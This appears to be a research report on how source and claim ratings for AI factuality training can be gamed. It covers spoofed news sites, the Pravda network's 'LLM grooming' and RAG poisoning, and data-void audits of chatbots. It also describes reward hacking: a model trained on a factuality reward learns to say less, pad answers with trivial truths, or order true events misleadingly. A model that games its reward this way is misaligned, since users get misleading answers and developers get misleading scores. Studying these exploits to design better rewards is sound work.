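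An outsider can spend years earning a good source rating, or can immediately exploit a trusted outlet's rating by copying the look of its site, buying its web address when the owner gives it up, or falsely attributing a story to it. In September 2024 the American government seized web domains that Russian agencies had used for copies of Western news sites, including the BBC's. A month earlier, Elon Musk had shared a post on his platform X with a fake screenshot of a Daily Telegraph headline.

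Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025), in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, give examples of false attribution and test how well it works on people. In May and June 2023 they showed each of 2,580 British WhatsApp users a mock-up of one randomly chosen message about climate change or voter identification. The message was either true or false, and it either carried the BBC News logo and a link or named no source. One false message predicted that the Sun's natural cycle would cool the Earth by 2°C this century, while the true version put the drop at 0.1°C to 0.2°C.

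Participants then rated the message from 0 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true). These are the averages:

| | True message | False message |
|---|---|---|
| BBC News named | 2.01 | 1.89 |
| No source named | 1.84 | 1.65 |

The BBC's name raised belief in false messages by 0.24 points and in true ones by 0.17, and chance could easily explain the difference. People believed false messages with the BBC's name about as much as true messages without it. They were also about equally willing to forward true and false messages with the BBC's name (0.85 and 0.87, where 1 means "probably not").

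Vaccari and colleagues call responses to true and false BBC messages statistically indistinguishable. That slightly overstates the result for how much participants believed the messages, because the published intervals imply that the gap of 0.13 only just misses the usual threshold for significance. All the effects were small. The BBC's name accounted for 0.8% of the variation in belief, and the truth of the message for 0.5%. Language models may respond differently from the human participants, though swapping trust labels also changed some models' verdicts in the TRUSTSWAP test.

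A training pipeline has an advantage over a WhatsApp user because it can look up the exact domain. A copy of the BBC's site at another address has no rating, however convincing it looks. But the lookup doesn't help when the false attribution is in the text. A forum post that begins "BBC News reports" gets the forum's rating, but a model that infers sources from wording could still learn the claim as something the BBC said.

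The lookup also fails when someone buys a rated domain, because the address is still the one the rater approved. Raters could suspend a site's score whenever the site is sold, but this would also suspend the scores of honest newspapers with new owners.

Some outsiders imitate a type of outlet, such as local news, instead of a particular one. In *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims*, Sadeghi (2024) reported that leading chatbots repeated stories from fake local news sites in a third of their answers and cited the sites as authorities. A pipeline that treats every unrated site as reliable would have let all of them in.

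### Good form without accuracy

A publisher can also improve the score of its existing site. Suppose a site has five uncorrected failed fact checks, perfect marks for sourcing and balance, and no information about who runs it. MBFC would give it 0.40 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.5, or "Mixed". If the owner adds the missing information, the score improves to 2.0, or "Mostly Factual", although the articles are no more accurate than before.

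NewsGuard's points are harder to collect this way. A dishonest site could get all 25 transparency points, 12.5 for separating news from opinion and 10 for plain headlines, for a total of 47.5. To reach 60, it would also have to persuade an analyst that it reports responsibly or corrects its errors. It might correct small errors and leave the big falsehoods alone, but an analyst who knew about the falsehoods should refuse the points for corrections.

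Publishers can also exploit MBFC's rule of ignoring corrected errors. A publisher can run a false story while interest is high and correct it later without lowering its score, but by then other sites and training sets may have copies. Counting corrected errors would remove this loophole but penalize honest newspapers for admitting mistakes.

Raters could also drop the transparency points, but they would lose a sign of quality that is easy to check. For most small sites, they would have few fact checks to use instead.

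### Flooding the web from new domains

An outsider can also publish from domains that nobody has rated. The best-documented case is a network of pro-Russian sites called Pravda. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the network has 150 domains, which would average about 66 articles a day each.

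The sites' content takes little work to write because almost none of it is original. According to Riddle, an online journal about Russia, the sites republish pro-government Russian blogs and media. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, says an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea manages the network, according to Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*.

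Viginum also found that someone had systematically inserted links to the sites into Wikipedia articles. This could distort source ratings based on Wikipedia, such as those from the classifier that D'Ignazi and colleagues built. However, their classifier uses how long a citation survives, so a link that an editor soon removes would count against the site.

Researchers disagree about whether the Pravda network's many articles affect chatbots' answers. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports a NewsGuard audit that tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. NewsGuard asked, for example, why Ukraine's President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, which he had not done. The chatbots repeated the false story in 34% of answers, debunked it in 48% and gave no clear answer in 18%.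 Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles.

Sadeghi and Blachez conclude that the network is deliberately infiltrating the material that chatbots retrieve. This tactic is called LLM grooming, a term that also covers attempts to get false text into training data. They quote Dougan, who told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* blames gaps in news coverage instead. On 22 April 2025, researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They ran each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used the link to support the claim.

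| Prompts | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Five from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five about very specific claims on Pravda sites | 160 | 20 (13%) |
| Three about widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, the citations should have appeared for all kinds of prompts. They appeared only for data voids, which are obscure subjects on which reputable outlets had published little or nothing. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

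The choice of prompts can't explain the whole gap between 34% and 5%. Even if all 21 supporting answers came from NewsGuard's five prompts, they would be only 13% of the 160. The rest of the gap must come from the ten stories the researchers did not retest, the other chatbots, the marking, or changes to the chatbots in the weeks between the tests. Both sides have weaknesses. NewsGuard sells ratings, so it benefits from alarm about unreliable sites, and the academic study ran on a single day and used only English prompts.

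The two explanations also overlap. A publisher who invents an event creates a data void, because reputable outlets seldom report on things that didn't happen. The researchers acknowledge that someone may create such voids on purpose.

### Findings from 2026

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested this situation in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) by asking Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and GDI says it had not. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims.

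| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of those, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |

Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all 128 answers, and Mistral did so in about 34%. These rates apply to data voids, not to ordinary questions. When GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, the replies ranged from "there is no evidence" to a flat statement that Russia held the village.

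GDI then tested a source-based fix by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites turned up for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. But the model agreed with the claim about as often either way (10 and 13 answers out of 34), and the sample is too small to detect a modest effect.

One possible reason is that other sites had already repeated the claims. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes how false stories spread through fringe outlets until chatbots pick them up. ISD, a research institute that studies extremism and disinformation, found that some chatbots struggled to recognise Russian state content when third-party sites had republished it.

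Almost a fifth of the answers in ISD's audit cited Russian state-attributed sources, many of them under EU sanctions. The campaign group Reporters Without Borders found chatbots still using sanctioned outlets in September 2026, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026). The sanctioned outlets didn't need to game a rating, because the chatbots used them even though they were on an official list.

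Flooding may become more elaborate. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The plans include about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany and reference sites that resemble Wikipedia. At least three of the reference sites went online before their hosting company blocked them. The documents don't show whether the plans worked, and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* points out that such campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

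All these audits test the answers of finished chatbots, most of which can search the web. None shows that Pravda articles changed what a model learned in training, and ISD says researchers have too little data to tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale. A developer could keep new domains out of the training text by accepting only rated sites, but that would also exclude every honest site that no one has rated, including most of those outside the English-speaking world.

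### Saying less

A model trained on claim ratings can exploit them by making only a few safe claims. Suppose the reward is precision, the share of claims that are supported. An answer with two claims, both supported, scores 2 / 2 = 1.0, while one with ten claims, nine of them supported, scores 9 / 10 = 0.9. Training favours the short answer, although the long one gives the user nine true claims instead of two.

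More generally, take an answer with S supported claims out of T, and add a claim that has probability p of being supported. The expected precision becomes

(S + p) / (T + 1)

When an answer is rated by the share of its claims that are true, adding a claim raises the expected rating only if the claim's chance of being true is higher than the current share. A perfect answer can't gain from another claim, and its expected rating falls if there is any doubt about that claim. An answer that is 40% right gains, on average, from any claim with a better than 40% chance of being true, so the same reward encourages a weak model to guess.

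The VeriScore-based reward that adds 1 to the denominator reverses the ranking in the first example, since 2 / 3 = 0.67 is less than 9 / 11 = 0.82. But every additional safe claim also raises the reward, even in a perfect answer.

### A fixed charge for each claim

A reward from April 2026 addresses the problem more directly. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, charge the model a fixed penalty, ε, for each claim it makes:

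reward = sum over all claims of (z − ε)

Here z is 1 if the evidence supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. A supported claim therefore earns 1 − ε and an unsupported one loses ε. If a claim has probability p of being right, stating it changes the expected reward by

p × (1 − ε) + (1 − p) × (−ε) = p − ε

The model gains by stating the claim only when p is greater than ε. Unlike the threshold under precision, this one does not depend on how good the rest of the answer is. Liu and Wang set ε to 0.6, so a right claim scores 0.4 and a wrong one scores −0.6.

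| Answer | Precision | Reward at ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Two claims, both right | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Ten claims, nine right | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Ten claims, six right | 0.6 | 0 |
| Two useful claims and 20 trivial ones, all right | 1.0 | 8.8 |

A higher ε makes the model more cautious. When ε is 0, any claim with some chance of being right is worth stating. When ε is 1, a right claim earns nothing and a wrong one loses a full point, so the model can only lower its score by stating something it might get wrong. In the experiments, answers at ε = 1.0 became conservative and left out more of the facts they should have contained.

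The derivation assumes that the verifier is always right. If it accepts a share a of true claims and a share b of false ones, stating a claim pays when

p > (ε − b) / (a − b)

The verifier in the earlier examples accepts 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so at ε = 0.6 a claim needs only a 53% chance of being true. A stricter verifier that accepts 70% of true claims and 3% of false ones raises the threshold to 85%. A developer who sets ε without measuring the verifier's errors doesn't know how cautious the reward will make the model.

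The model also needs a roughly accurate estimate of how likely each claim is to be right. Liu and Wang therefore first train it to write a confidence beside each claim, then apply the penalty. They drop claims with a confidence below 0.8 from the final answer. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the whole method raised the accuracy of claims in biographies from 45.7% to 65.9%. The confidence training contributed more than the penalty stage, which added only the last 1.2 points, and 1.9 and 0.4 points on two other question sets. VeriScore supplied the verdicts in both training and testing, so some of the gain may be specific to that tool.

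### Padding with trivial truths

As the last row of the table shows, even with the penalty, every claim that is certain to be right earns 0.4, whether or not anybody wants to know it. Liu and Wang have another language model check that the answer is relevant and that its claims are verifiable, and an answer that fails gets −1. This check should stop a model from answering a question about Ada Brennick with facts about bridges, but probably not from saying "Ada Brennick was a person", which is relevant, verifiable and true.

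Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, measured how far such sentences can raise a score. They wrote a few example biographies full of obvious facts and a few that repeated one easy fact in different words. They used these to generate more examples, then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, on them. Their fix is the filter in the last column.

| Biographies by | FActScore | FActScore with the filter |
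|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |

On the unfiltered score, GPT-2 with a few tricks rated far higher for factuality than an ordinary Mistral model. Padding could also hide errors. When researchers falsified about half of the supported facts in good biographies and then added obvious sentences, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals.

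The filter works between splitting the answer into claims and checking them:

1. The developer lists facts that are true of almost anything in the domain, such as "this person exists".
2. A model estimates the probability of each claim given those facts, and the claim's weight is the negative logarithm of that probability. A claim with a probability of 0.99 weighs 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.01 weighs 4.6.
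3. A program picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. Only these go to the verifier.

The claim "Ada Brennick was a person" would get almost no weight and be removed. "Ada Brennick was an engineer" would be removed if the answer also said she was an Irish engineer.

The filter needs extra computation, and someone has to write or generate the list of obvious facts for each domain. It also removes obvious facts from honest answers. With the filter, an ordinary Mistral model's score on medical questions fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues accept that other tricks may still work. They used the filter to score finished text, not as a reward.

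They also taught the models to pad, so their experiment doesn't show that a model would learn to pad on its own. The results from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues suggest it would, since the version of their reward with the highest precision produced answers full of true but irrelevant statements.

### True statements in a misleading order

Suppose a minister sells her shares in a company, the company then announces heavy losses, and the minister resigns. A reader will suspect that she knew about the losses when she sold. If an answer puts the announcement before the sale, the sale looks innocent. A verifier that only checks whether each event happened will still rate all three claims true.

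Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from this idea. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and had GPT-4o mini split each one into events, shuffle them, and rewrite them as a smooth story in the new order. They made four false versions of each summary, from heavily shuffled to barely changed. In a sample of 200, human annotators judged that at least 96% had a new meaning but unaltered events.

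The measure is how often a tool scores the correct summary above a false one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Tool | Average over the four versions |
|---|---|
| FActScore, claim by claim | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, reading the whole text | 64.2% |
| DoveScore, the proposed repair | 65.3% |

FActScore was no better than a coin toss, and the tools did better the more text they judged at once. DoveScore separates events from descriptions and adds a check on the order of the events:

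score = α × events × order + (1 − α) × descriptions

"Events" is the share of events that are correct, "descriptions" is the share of descriptions that are correct, and α is the proportion of facts that are events. "Order" is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. In the minister's case, all three events are correct but one of the three pairs is reversed, so DoveScore gives 1 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.67, while a claim-by-claim score gives 1.0.

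The repair works less well in practice than in theory. It beats FActScore by 15 points but beats the same language model reading the whole text by only one point. It also needs an extra sorting step and a reference text that makes the order clear. Having the model read the whole text is simpler but doesn't show which claim is wrong. A verifier could also treat "the sale came after the announcement" as an atomic claim and refute it.

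The tools tested ran on small or older models, and tools built on the leading models of late 2026 may do better. Zheng and colleagues also tested only stories that a program had shuffled, so it is unclear how often training would lead a model to use this trick. Their fix would not have caught the Tribune's headline, because its events were in the right order.

### Planted evidence

An outsider can change a verifier's verdict by changing what its search finds. When the false material is on sites that look credible, the British think tank Demos calls this RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) poisoning. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports on Demos's study of 3,000 answers from five models. In one answer, a Mistral model confirmed a false story that linked senior Ukrainian officials to cryptocurrency mining at state power stations. The model's source was the Foundation to Battle Injustice,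 a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions.

About one in six answers supported or amplified the foundation's claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% rebutted them. These were answers to users, but a verifier with the same search tool could find the same pages. If that verifier supplied the reward, training would teach the model to repeat the planted claims, even after the pages were gone.

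How many pages an outsider has to plant depends on the reward. VeriScore credits only claims that the search results support, so the outsider needs at least one page supporting the claim. The binary reward from Chen, Asai and colleagues gives full marks unless a retrieved document contradicts the answer, so an invented claim about a subject that no reputable outlet covers can pass without any planted pages.

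Developers can limit the search to highly rated sites, but the claim rating is then only as reliable as the source ratings. They can also have the verifier answer "not enough information" when every report goes back to one interested party. Claude did something similar in one answer about Volnoye, noting that all the reports it had found came from Russian state media quoting the defence ministry. The drawback of this rule is that a true story with a single origin, such as a newspaper's exclusive, gets no credit until somebody confirms it.

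### Comparing the attacks

False attribution takes almost no money or effort, while a network like Pravda needs sites, software and people to run them. Exploiting a reward takes no extra effort, because training already involves searching for exploits. In the last stage of Liu and Wang's method, the model wrote four answers to each of 4,000 questions, which gave it 16,000 chances to produce an answer that the reward scored too highly.

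A successful attack on a source rating affects everything on the site, so buying one trusted domain could put thousands of false labels into a training set. A page planted to fool a claim rating affects that claim and others close to it. But a habit that a model learns from a flawed reward can affect its answers on every subject, including those no outsider has an interest in manipulating.

Padding is the easiest trick to notice if the developer measures something besides the reward. A judge model that compares answers can catch it, as one did for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, and counting claims shows when answers are shrinking. Attacks on source ratings happen in public, where researchers and hosting companies can spot them, but a bought domain keeps its old score until the rater reviews it again.

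Misleading order and planted evidence can go unnoticed the longest, because they pass the automatic check that should catch them. Finding them takes a reader who already knows the subject, and in a data void there may be very few such readers.

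## How far fact-checks depend on trusted sources

A verifier that searches only highly rated sites depends on source ratings, and human fact-checkers rely on publishers too. Park's coders checked political articles partly against leading newspapers. If every claim rating worked this way, a developer who combined claim ratings with source ratings would count much of the same information twice.

### Where trust in publishers comes in

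A developer who wants to use human verdicts must first decide whose to accept. The usual credential comes from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute, an American journalism organisation. Its certified members must pass a yearly assessment of their fairness, non-partisanship, and openness about sources, funding and methods. The certificate is therefore a source rating for fact-checkers, since the assessment, like most of NewsGuard's criteria, covers how an organisation works rather than how many of its verdicts were right.

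The network also supports many fact-checkers financially. According to IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 53.3% of the 137 organisations that answered the question had received grants or other help from the network.

The developer also has to decide what counts as evidence. In Amatya's study, the same biographies scored much lower when checked against Wikipedia than against the web, probably in part because Wikipedia leaves out some of the facts. When a verifier searches the whole web, the search engine's ranking determines which publishers the verifier reads.

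### Trusted source alignment

In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues at Google (2023) tested how far language models agree with certified fact-checkers. They define trusted source alignment as a model's tendency to agree with trusted publishers when the facts are uncertain or disputed. They distinguish it from truthfulness because "even trusted publishers make mistakes".

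Their test, FactCheckQA, worked as follows:

1. They collected English-language fact-checks from IFCN-certified organisations and removed claims that made no sense alone, such as those about a video. This left 20,871 claims.
2. A program sorted the verdicts by their wording. It labelled 12,515 claims (60%) false, 1,710 (8%) true and 6,646 (32%) "other", which includes half-truths, satire and claims that used to be true.
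3. They asked models from Google's PaLM-2 family about the 14,225 claims labelled true or false, such as whether scribbling on a banknote makes it invalid. The model had to answer yes or no.

Each question included a date and a country, because some answers depend on them. For example, "Both female Prime Ministers have been Conservatives" was true in Britain in 2019 but false in 2023, because a third woman had held the office by then.

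A program that answers "No" to everything would match 12,515 of the 14,225 verdicts, or 88%. Bashlovkina and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives true and false claims equal weight however many there are of each:

balanced accuracy = (share of true claims accepted + share of false claims rejected) / 2

Always answering "No" scores (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.50, the same as guessing. The table's ordinary accuracy figures can be calculated from the two columns before them.

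| Model | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Ordinary accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "No" | 0% | 100% | 88% | 0.50 |
| PaLM-2, smallest | 5% | 96% | 85% | 0.51 |
| PaLM-2, medium | 67% | 77% | 76% | 0.72 |
| PaLM-2, largest | 83% | 77% | 78% | 0.80 |

Ordinary accuracy would rank the smallest model first, although it rejected nearly every claim. A reward for matching fact-checkers' verdicts would have the same bias toward rejection. A developer could correct this by counting each true claim about 7.3 times as heavily as each false one, because there are 12,515 false claims and only 1,710 true ones.

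The 0.80 score measures agreement with the fact-checkers, so a model would score lower for correctly rejecting a mistaken verdict. The test also doesn't distinguish models that worked out an answer from models that had memorised the fact-check. Giving the medium model the top ten Google results for each claim raised its score only from 0.72 to 0.74.

The wording of the question mattered much more. When asked to explain why a claim was true, the medium model accepted more than 80% of the false claims, including the claim that Munich is the capital of Germany.

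These models are now outdated. Thibault and colleagues later tested GPT-4 on many sets of labelled claims, with and without web search. On LIAR-New, a set of statements checked by PolitiFact, searching raised its F1 score from 63.6% to 69.7%. On LIAR, an older PolitiFact set, searching lowered it from 50.7% to 44.8%. GPT-4 is now old too, and *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* found in 2026 that newer models are better at telling true claims from false ones. Bad labels are therefore a bigger problem, because a strong model may lose marks for disagreeing with them. Thibault and colleagues think that simple scores against such labels are no longer a proper way to evaluate the leading models.

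### The claims that get checked

PolitiFact chooses statements that would make a typical person wonder whether they are true. Fact-checkers are right to spend their time this way, but as a result we can learn little about ordinary statements from their verdicts. In FactCheckQA, 88% of the clear verdicts were "false", but that figure is not an estimate of how often people say false things.

Selection also affects how often a model is right when it rejects a statement. Suppose the largest PaLM-2 model judged 1,000 statements from a newspaper that is right 95% of the time, with the same error rates as in the table. It would reject about 162 of the 950 true statements and 38 of the 50 false ones, so only 19% of its rejections would be correct, compared with 97% on the fact-checkers' claims. The model would probably do better on the newspaper, since ordinary statements are easier. The medium model,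 for example, accepted almost every true statement about capital cities. Still, a developer can't assume that a verifier's record on fact-checked claims will hold for ordinary text.

A model trained on selected claims can also learn patterns in how they were selected. Thibault and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier on only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, and in six collections of claims it predicted the verdicts suspiciously well. In one of them, TruthSeeker2023, nearly all tweets that mention politicians are labelled false, though the labels vary more for tweets that mention Trump. Tweets containing "vaccines" are consistently labelled false and those containing "marijuana" true, so a model could score well on this dataset without checking any claims.

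### Claims that nobody can judge as written

In most of the datasets that Thibault and colleagues surveyed, many claims were too vague to judge even with a search. The exceptions included FEVER, FEVEROUS and HoVer, where annotators wrote the claims from Wikipedia articles. These claims are clear partly because they come from a single trusted source. Longer passages were vague less often than single claims because they keep more context.

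A fact-checker who rates an ambiguous sentence as false has usually seen the speech or post it came from. A developer who has only the sentence and the verdict has to trust that the fact-checker interpreted the sentence correctly.

Fact-checkers can also give different verdicts on a clear claim even when none of them has a fact wrong. One claim in FactCheckQA is that 19.2 million people in the UK declined a first Covid-19 vaccine. Full Fact called this an overestimate because the figure included many children who had never been offered the vaccine and assumed too large a population. Another organisation might call the same claim "false" or "misleading", and a program that sorts verdicts by their wording could treat these verdicts as disagreements.

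In two of the studies of automatic verifiers, people who saw the same evidence disagreed on about a quarter of the claims. These people were not professional fact-checkers, who have more training but also choose their own evidence. High agreement among professionals wouldn't prove their verdicts correct, since two organisations that rely on the same news report will both repeat its mistakes.

### Who supplies claim ratings now

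Fewer organisations produce human verdicts now than two years ago. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counts 437 active fact-checking projects on 1 June 2026, down from a high of 464 in 2024. In 2025, ten opened and more than 30 stopped posting. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had been fact-checkers' largest source of money. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its US fact-checking partnerships, which affected ten organisations, according to Poynter (2025). Meta replaced them with Community Notes, where users add context to posts and people with differing views decide which notes are helpful. Readers therefore rely on agreement among people who often disagree, rather than on a certified publisher. Posts that receive notes are not penalised, according to Engadget's *Meta is entering its post-truth era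 on Monday*.

Meta has kept its fact-checkers elsewhere so far. A year after the announcement, it said it had no concrete plans to end the programme in Poland or other European markets, according to XYZ's *Meta’s fact-checking U-turn*. But the average share of fact-checkers' revenue that came from Meta fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025, and grants are now their largest source of revenue.

Google has made fact-checks less visible. FactCheckQA depended on ClaimReview, a set of tags that shows search engines which claim an article checks and the verdict. In June 2025 Google said it would stop supporting these tags in search results, along with six other types of structured data, because they are "not commonly used in Search" (PPC Land, *Google deprecates seven structured data types to simplify search results*, 2025). Full Fact objected in *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025)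 that this makes reliable information harder to find.

Google had told the EU that people there saw its fact-check snippets 120 million times in the first half of 2024, according to beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*. That is only about one view for every four residents.

Developers can still get the data. Google's *Fact Check Tools API* documents a service for searching fact-checks, and ClaimReview remains an open standard that any company can use. Poynter (2025) reports that some fact-checkers already use it to give cues to chatbots. But fewer organisations may add the tags now that Google's search results no longer use them.

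Fact-checkers have turned to AI to work faster with less money, according to *The future of fact checking in the algorithmic society*. A developer who trains a model on their verdicts may therefore be training it partly on the output of other models.

### The government's dispute with NewsGuard

Source ratings have become the subject of a legal dispute in the US. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, demanded NewsGuard's records on its ratings, methods and customers. The FTC was investigating whether advertisers and their agencies had illegally agreed to withhold advertising from certain publishers. NewsGuard handed over 41,183 pages, then refused to provide more and sued in February 2026, calling the demand retaliation for its journalism.

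The FTC dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records on 16 April 2026, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The FTC said it no longer needed them because it had settled with three advertising groups. A judge then denied NewsGuard an injunction against the FTC, finding that the company had not shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. The latest reported step is an October 2026 hearing, where the appeals judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the company had suffered (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

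The settlements may matter more to NewsGuard than the demand did. They bar the agencies from directing advertising based on opinions about the truth of news reporting or about journalistic standards, unless an advertiser asks them to. An agency that draws up a list for one client can't offer it to others, as Proskauer's *FTC focus ad deal signals viewpoint suppression is a risk* explains. Havas later settled too, so all six of the largest agencies are now under such orders, according to the FTC.

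The orders cover advertising, so language model developers can still license the ratings. But NewsGuard said in January 2026 that complying with the demand had cost more than 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. If the company loses that business, it may have less to spend on rating sites.

### Are the raters biased?

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media, and of going easy on large left-leaning outlets. In the FTC's *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, he denies that the investigation was retaliation. He says that NewsGuard was one of seventeen organisations with outstanding demands, and that the FTC's concern was collusion among advertisers. Even someone who thinks the ratings are fair could reasonably worry that, if every large agency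 uses the same list, an outlet can lose most of its advertising because of one rater's mistake. If several developers filtered their training text with the same list, a wrongly excluded outlet would be missing from all their models' training data.

In its *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026), NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that many conservative outlets outscore comparable liberal ones. Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, for example, and the Daily Caller higher than the Daily Kos. It adds that it also has critics on the left, including Consortium News, whose defamation suit a court dismissed.

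Neither side's argument shows whether NewsGuard is biased. NewsGuard chose its own examples, and a rater that is biased on average could still produce such examples. A lower average score for conservative sites wouldn't prove bias either, since those sites might be less accurate.

A better test compares ratings with the accuracy of articles. If NewsGuard were stricter with the right, the right-wing outlets that passed should be more accurate than the left-wing ones that passed. In Park's sample they were much less accurate. This is some evidence against a bias towards the left, but the sample was small. A critic could also object that the coders used leading newspapers as evidence, since the critic thinks NewsGuard rates some of those papers too leniently.

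Fact-checkers face similar charges. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, likened its fact-checking programme to censorship. PolitiFact's *Meta ending third party fact checking partnership* replies that fact-checkers could not remove posts, that Meta decided when to remove them, and that Meta exempted politicians from the checks. PolitiFact was a partner in the programme, but Meta also says in its description of the programme that fact-checkers do not remove content.

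That rebuts the charge of censorship, but not the charge of bias in choosing what to check. Suppose two parties each make 100 false statements, and a fact-checker covers 40 from one and 20 from the other. All 60 verdicts can be correct, and a model trained on them could still learn to associate falsehood with the first party. Checking equal numbers from each would also mislead the model if one party really made more false statements. So counting verdicts by party can't show whether the selection was fair.

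### What survives without a trusted publisher

Parts of some claim checks need no trust in any news outlet or fact-checker.

| Claim | What can settle it | What you still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ten claims, nine of them supported, give a precision of 90% | Arithmetic | Nothing beyond the two numbers |
| Scribbling on an Indian banknote makes it invalid | The central bank's rules | That the document is genuine |
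| Trump told a Georgia investigator to "find the fraud" | The recording of the call | That the recording is genuine and complete |
| Seven million patients are on England's waiting list | The definition in the official statistics | That the statisticians describe their count correctly |
| Russia fired the missile that hit Przewodów | An investigation with access to the evidence | The investigators |

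Checking arithmetic requires the least trust, because anyone can redo the calculation. The original document or recording, if genuine, is enough to check what a rule says or what was said on a phone call, even if its publisher is often wrong about other things. For instance, a verifier can check the address of a central bank's website without a reliability score for the bank.

Official statistics require more trust from the reader. Their definitions show that the waiting list counts cases, which is enough to correct the newspaper's sentence, but a reader can't recount seven million cases. For the missile, the public had only reports from people who had access to the evidence and whose governments had an interest in the answer.

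A developer could therefore have a verifier look for original material first, and record whether each verdict is based on that material or only on other publishers' reports. Verdicts based on original material are largely independent of source ratings, so it makes sense to combine them with those ratings. Verdicts based only on other publishers' reports partly repeat the source ratings, and much of the news about distant events can only be checked this way on the day it appears.
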